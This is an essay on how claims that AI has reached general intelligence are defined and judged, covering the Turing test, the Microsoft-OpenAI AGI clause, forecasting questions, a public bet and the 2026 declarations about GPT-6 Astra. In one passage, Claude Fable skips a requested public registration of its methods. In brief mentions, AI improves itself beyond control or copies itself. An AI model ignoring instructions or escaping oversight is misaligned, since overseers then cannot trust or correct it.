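In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. He also expected that by then people would speak of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them. The first prediction came true about 25 years late, when judges in the 2025 experiment with GPT-4.5 picked the real person only 27% of the time. The second still has not come true. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes people who think language models have passed the test and so show signs of intelligence, others who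 think they have passed without being intelligent, and others who think they have not passed.

Those who dismissed the result could cite an objection that predated it, since Block had published his argument about stored conversations in 1981, long before any machine came close to passing. The experiment also gives them some support, because GPT-4.5 did so well only when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of person. Without that instruction, judges took it for the human 36% of the time. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a new "Turing-AGI Test" on the grounds that the traditional one can't reliably detect AGI.

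But GPT-4.5 could do far more than Deep Blue. Besides chatting, it could explain a tax form or write a computer program. Someone in 1990 who expected a machine that conversed well to be useful for many other things would have been right, so it would be wrong to dismiss the Turing test entirely.

Knowing what people said before a result helps distinguish denial from a reasonable change of mind. Someone who wrote that a machine able to do a certain task would be generally intelligent, and who now asks for more, should explain what they learned from the machine's success. "It searched millions of positions and can't do anything else" is a good explanation, but "It's only computation" isn't, because that would be true of any computer that passed any test. It also matters whether ordinary people could meet the new standard. Sometimes different people set the old and new standards, so nobody changed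 their mind.

Standards can also get easier. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AI researchers used to keep redrawing the boundary between machines and people to preserve it, while the leading AI companies now try to remove it. He says AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds this view. He points out that the first large language models were barely articulate but general, since people could ask them to do almost anything, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, has a much stricter standard. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do.

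Because the definitions differ so much, anyone who waits for the results can choose the definition that gives the answer they want. Stating the definition beforehand prevents this, and several people and companies did so between 2019 and 2024.

### The Microsoft contract

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract, so the companies needed a more precise one.

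In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a definition of AGI the year before. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract required systems that could outperform people at most commercially valuable work and earn the maximum returns due to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

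Profits are a poor measure of intelligence, even though accountants can count them. A company could earn $100 billion from an excellent system that can only do advertising, while a generally intelligent system could earn very little if competitors released equally good ones and prices collapsed. The wording also left room for argument. According to a report Willison quotes, the systems needed only "the ability" to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have claimed that ability before the money came in, and Microsoft could have denied it.

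On 28 October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several things depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

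Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI was declared, and would include models built after AGI. Even so, OpenAI stood to gain and Microsoft to lose from a finding that AGI had arrived, so there was good reason to bring in outsiders. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or specify what definition they would use. A panel that included both Agüera y Arcas and Bach might agree on everything a system could do and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

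As far as the public record shows, the panel never had to decide. On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) says its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and does not mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. A fixed date had replaced a condition the companies might have had to argue about, so when OpenAI's president said in September that AGI had probably arrived, the contract no longer gave anyone a reason to verify it.

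### The forecasting question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks users of the forecasting website Metaculus when a single AI system will meet four conditions. An older version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the same conditions to define AGI itself. Relabeling them as conditions for "weakly general" AI looks like the AI effect, but the new title may simply be more accurate, since the older version already described its bar as "arguably somewhat lower" than that of another test.

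Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, considered three of the four conditions met. But each of the three is open to some doubt.

| Condition | Mollick's tally | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Met by GPT-4.5 | The experiment may have been easier than the contest |
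| Score at least 90% on a robust test of what pronouns refer to, such as WinoGrande | Met by GPT-3 | OpenAI reported a best score of 77.7% for GPT-3 on WinoGrande |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages | Met by GPT-4 | The older version allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Not met | |

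The doubt about pronouns is probably out of date, because newer models are much better than GPT-3. The Turing test is more of a problem. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls it the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the system fail. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to recreate it. Metaculus faced this problem in a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which it closed in March 2025 with the answer "Ambiguous".

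Either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the system's developers can settle the question, so a believable company announcement could be enough. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

A system could meet all four conditions without being generally intelligent. Developers have known the tasks since 2020 and could train a system on each of them, and that system might still be useless in an office. To rule out a bundle of separate programs, the question requires one system that can, for example, explain its exam answers and describe its progress in the game, but a single system can also be narrow.

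A generally intelligent system could also fail to meet the conditions because it refuses to pretend to be human, was trained on too many SAT exams, or was never tested on the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. GPT-6 Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer actions than people needed, so *Montezuma's Revenge* is unlikely to be a fundamental barrier. However, it requires quick reactions that the ARC games do not.

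In October 2025, the forecasters estimated that all four conditions would be met in October 2027. By July 2026, the estimate listed on Metaculus had moved to August 2028. Models had improved a great deal in those nine months, so the forecasters may have been thinking more about when someone would run and accept the tests than about when a system could pass them.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

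Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Marcus is a critic of current AI methods and one of the three researchers who replied to Chen and colleagues. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. They agreed on ten tasks at three levels.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
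| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most able people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check |

Both men say that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If AI succeeds on at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

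A panel that both men accept will judge the bet. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide. They will ask whether a task is feasible at a reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. This prevents AI from missing the target just because nobody had a commercial reason to try a task, but the judges may have to guess what a system could have done.

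Even these written rules needed changes after Marcus and Brundage published what they thought was a finished list. They added that the obituaries should match those in the New York Times. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, which originally covered any published proof, they narrowed it to 20 papers that build on mathematics already available in a form that computers can check. Both changes are public and make the tasks clearer, so they hardly count as moving the goalposts.

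A system with roughly human intelligence would probably fail this test. The first two levels contain only six tasks, so a system must complete at least two of the hardest four to reach eight. Almost no person could do that, and one reader complained that the hardest tasks nearly required superintelligence. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

Passing the test in Marcus and Brundage's bet would be much stronger evidence than meeting Metaculus's four conditions, because its tasks are more varied and several are hard to prepare for. But a system that passed might still lack important abilities. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the bet to depend on progress in robotics. They also allow a system to be tailored somewhat to each task, and no task requires a system to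 remember what it learned last month.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows what the judges may have to decide. It might be a discovery of Nobel calibre, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. But the task allows "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge chose the approach. Claude's work in Lean is also evidence of skill at the proof task, though writing a new proof in Lean differs from translating someone else's from ordinary language.

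### The declarations of September 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to look back and say that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Kanchwala notes in *'AGI Has Arrived'* that Huang also mentioned the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI had used to train Astra.

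Brockman gave an opinion and a guess about what people will think later, whereas Huang stated the claim as fact. Both had a commercial interest in it, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to ask for their evidence. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither said what he meant by AGI or what test Astra had passed, which is a larger problem. The AGI Society, which lists a conference and a journal on the subject among its activities, therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

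The comparison leaves many gaps. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't account for. Other proposals include having a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar house and having a system do ordinary paid jobs. Astra's results on newer tests were very uneven. It solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI reported only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business tasks.

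The AGI Society also warns against giving Astra credit for another system's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a possible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped put it in a checkable form. The proof may be good evidence of OpenAI's progress, but it doesn't show that Astra is AGI.

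OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which makes it an obvious standard for Brockman's claim, and some results suggest that Astra did not meet it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's overall score matched that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm. Astra also ranked lower than Sol on a version of GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid work. A ranking can fall because competitors improve, so this does not mean that Astra was worse at the work. But it is hard to see why AGI, by the charter's definition, would have arrived with this model in particular.

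Live Science also reports that some of the published figures changed. A draft that OpenAI gave to journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the public version had 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, blamed "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with small changes to get the highest score. But both figures are ARC Prize's own results at different reasoning settings, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better one. OpenAI also lowered the published figure for Astra's rate of invented answers from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back, which is harder to explain.

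Experts who spoke to Information Age were sceptical. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such failure would be weak evidence against general intelligence, since people also have odd weaknesses. His better argument is that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to something new, which is only one part of human intelligence.

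Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's definitions. The company has also described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with what tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. Her reasoning supports only the weaker conclusion that neither Brockman nor his critics can show whether Astra is AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

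The consultancy Forrester defined its standard before seeing the result. It had predicted that AGI would develop in four stages and that the first, "competent AGI", would arrive between 2026 and 2030. After Astra's release, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* announced that this prediction was coming true. But the first stage requires only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision, so a system can meet it without being general.

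### "Jagged AGI" and claims of superintelligence

Mollick made a more careful judgement in November 2026, after using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. He concludes that Fable is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it is still well below human ability at important parts of many tasks.

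Mollick asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a game console, and it wrote six working games on the first attempt, apparently without any public instructions for the device. He also asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result and thinks it would have taken people months. But the first version was a dull fifteen-week website, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

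For a third task, Mollick asked Fable to find an open question about entrepreneurship and write a research paper on it. Fable estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thinks the paper is better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It is 182 pages long because Fable added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. He had also asked Fable to register its methods publicly before starting, but it didn't. No human has fully checked the results.

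Mollick's judgement is more useful than Brockman's because readers can see his definition and much of the work, and can disagree with him about either. But it is still one person's opinion of tasks he picked himself, and no human experts did the same tasks for comparison. Whether readers accept his "almost" depends on how much they value taste and the ability to notice one's own mistakes. An employer who has to check everything might consider weaknesses in either decisive, while a professor who enjoys giving feedback might not.

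Later that month, executives began making claims about superintelligence, a goal beyond AGI. Elon Musk said on 22 November that it had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he did not say which model he meant or give specific evidence. On the same day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). This was less than three months after Brockman's briefing, and nobody had settled whether AI had reached even AGI. For Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, human level was always "an arbitrary point". He told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

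Wang's post was mainly a warning. He wrote that AI could soon do AI research on its own, and that people could hardly keep control if it improved itself without limits. A warning can be reasonable on much weaker evidence than a claim of success, because people may need to prepare for something that might not happen.

### Acting before the answer is known

OpenAI had treated Astra this way in August. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased model had a "critical" level of cyber capability. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, this means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, more than three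 weeks after the restrictions took effect, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level.

A simple calculation shows why it made sense to act without knowing. Suppose that delaying a model costs $100 million, and that working on a dangerous model without extra controls would lead to $5 billion of damage, which the delay would prevent. The delay is worthwhile if

chance that the model is dangerous > 100 million / 5 billion = 2%

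A company that sees a 10% chance that its model is dangerous should restrict it, but should not announce that the model is dangerous, because that claim would have a 90% chance of being false. The evidence needed to justify a decision depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A claim that a goal has been reached needs enough evidence to show that it is likely to be true.

The cyber threshold also avoids much of the argument over definitions. Testers don't need to agree on what intelligence is to check whether a model can break into real software. People who worry about what AGI might do could draw up similar thresholds for other specific abilities, such as whether a model can design a dangerous virus or copy itself to other computers.

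This kind of rule also has weaknesses. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided whether Astra had reached it. A delay costs the company money, but a reputation for building dangerously powerful models may attract customers. "Cannot rule out" is also a very low standard unless someone defines what would count as ruling something out, since no test can prove that a model will never do something. A company could solve this by publishing the condition for lifting its restrictions, for instance that outside experts with a month of access fail to get the model to break into any of 20 well-defended systems.
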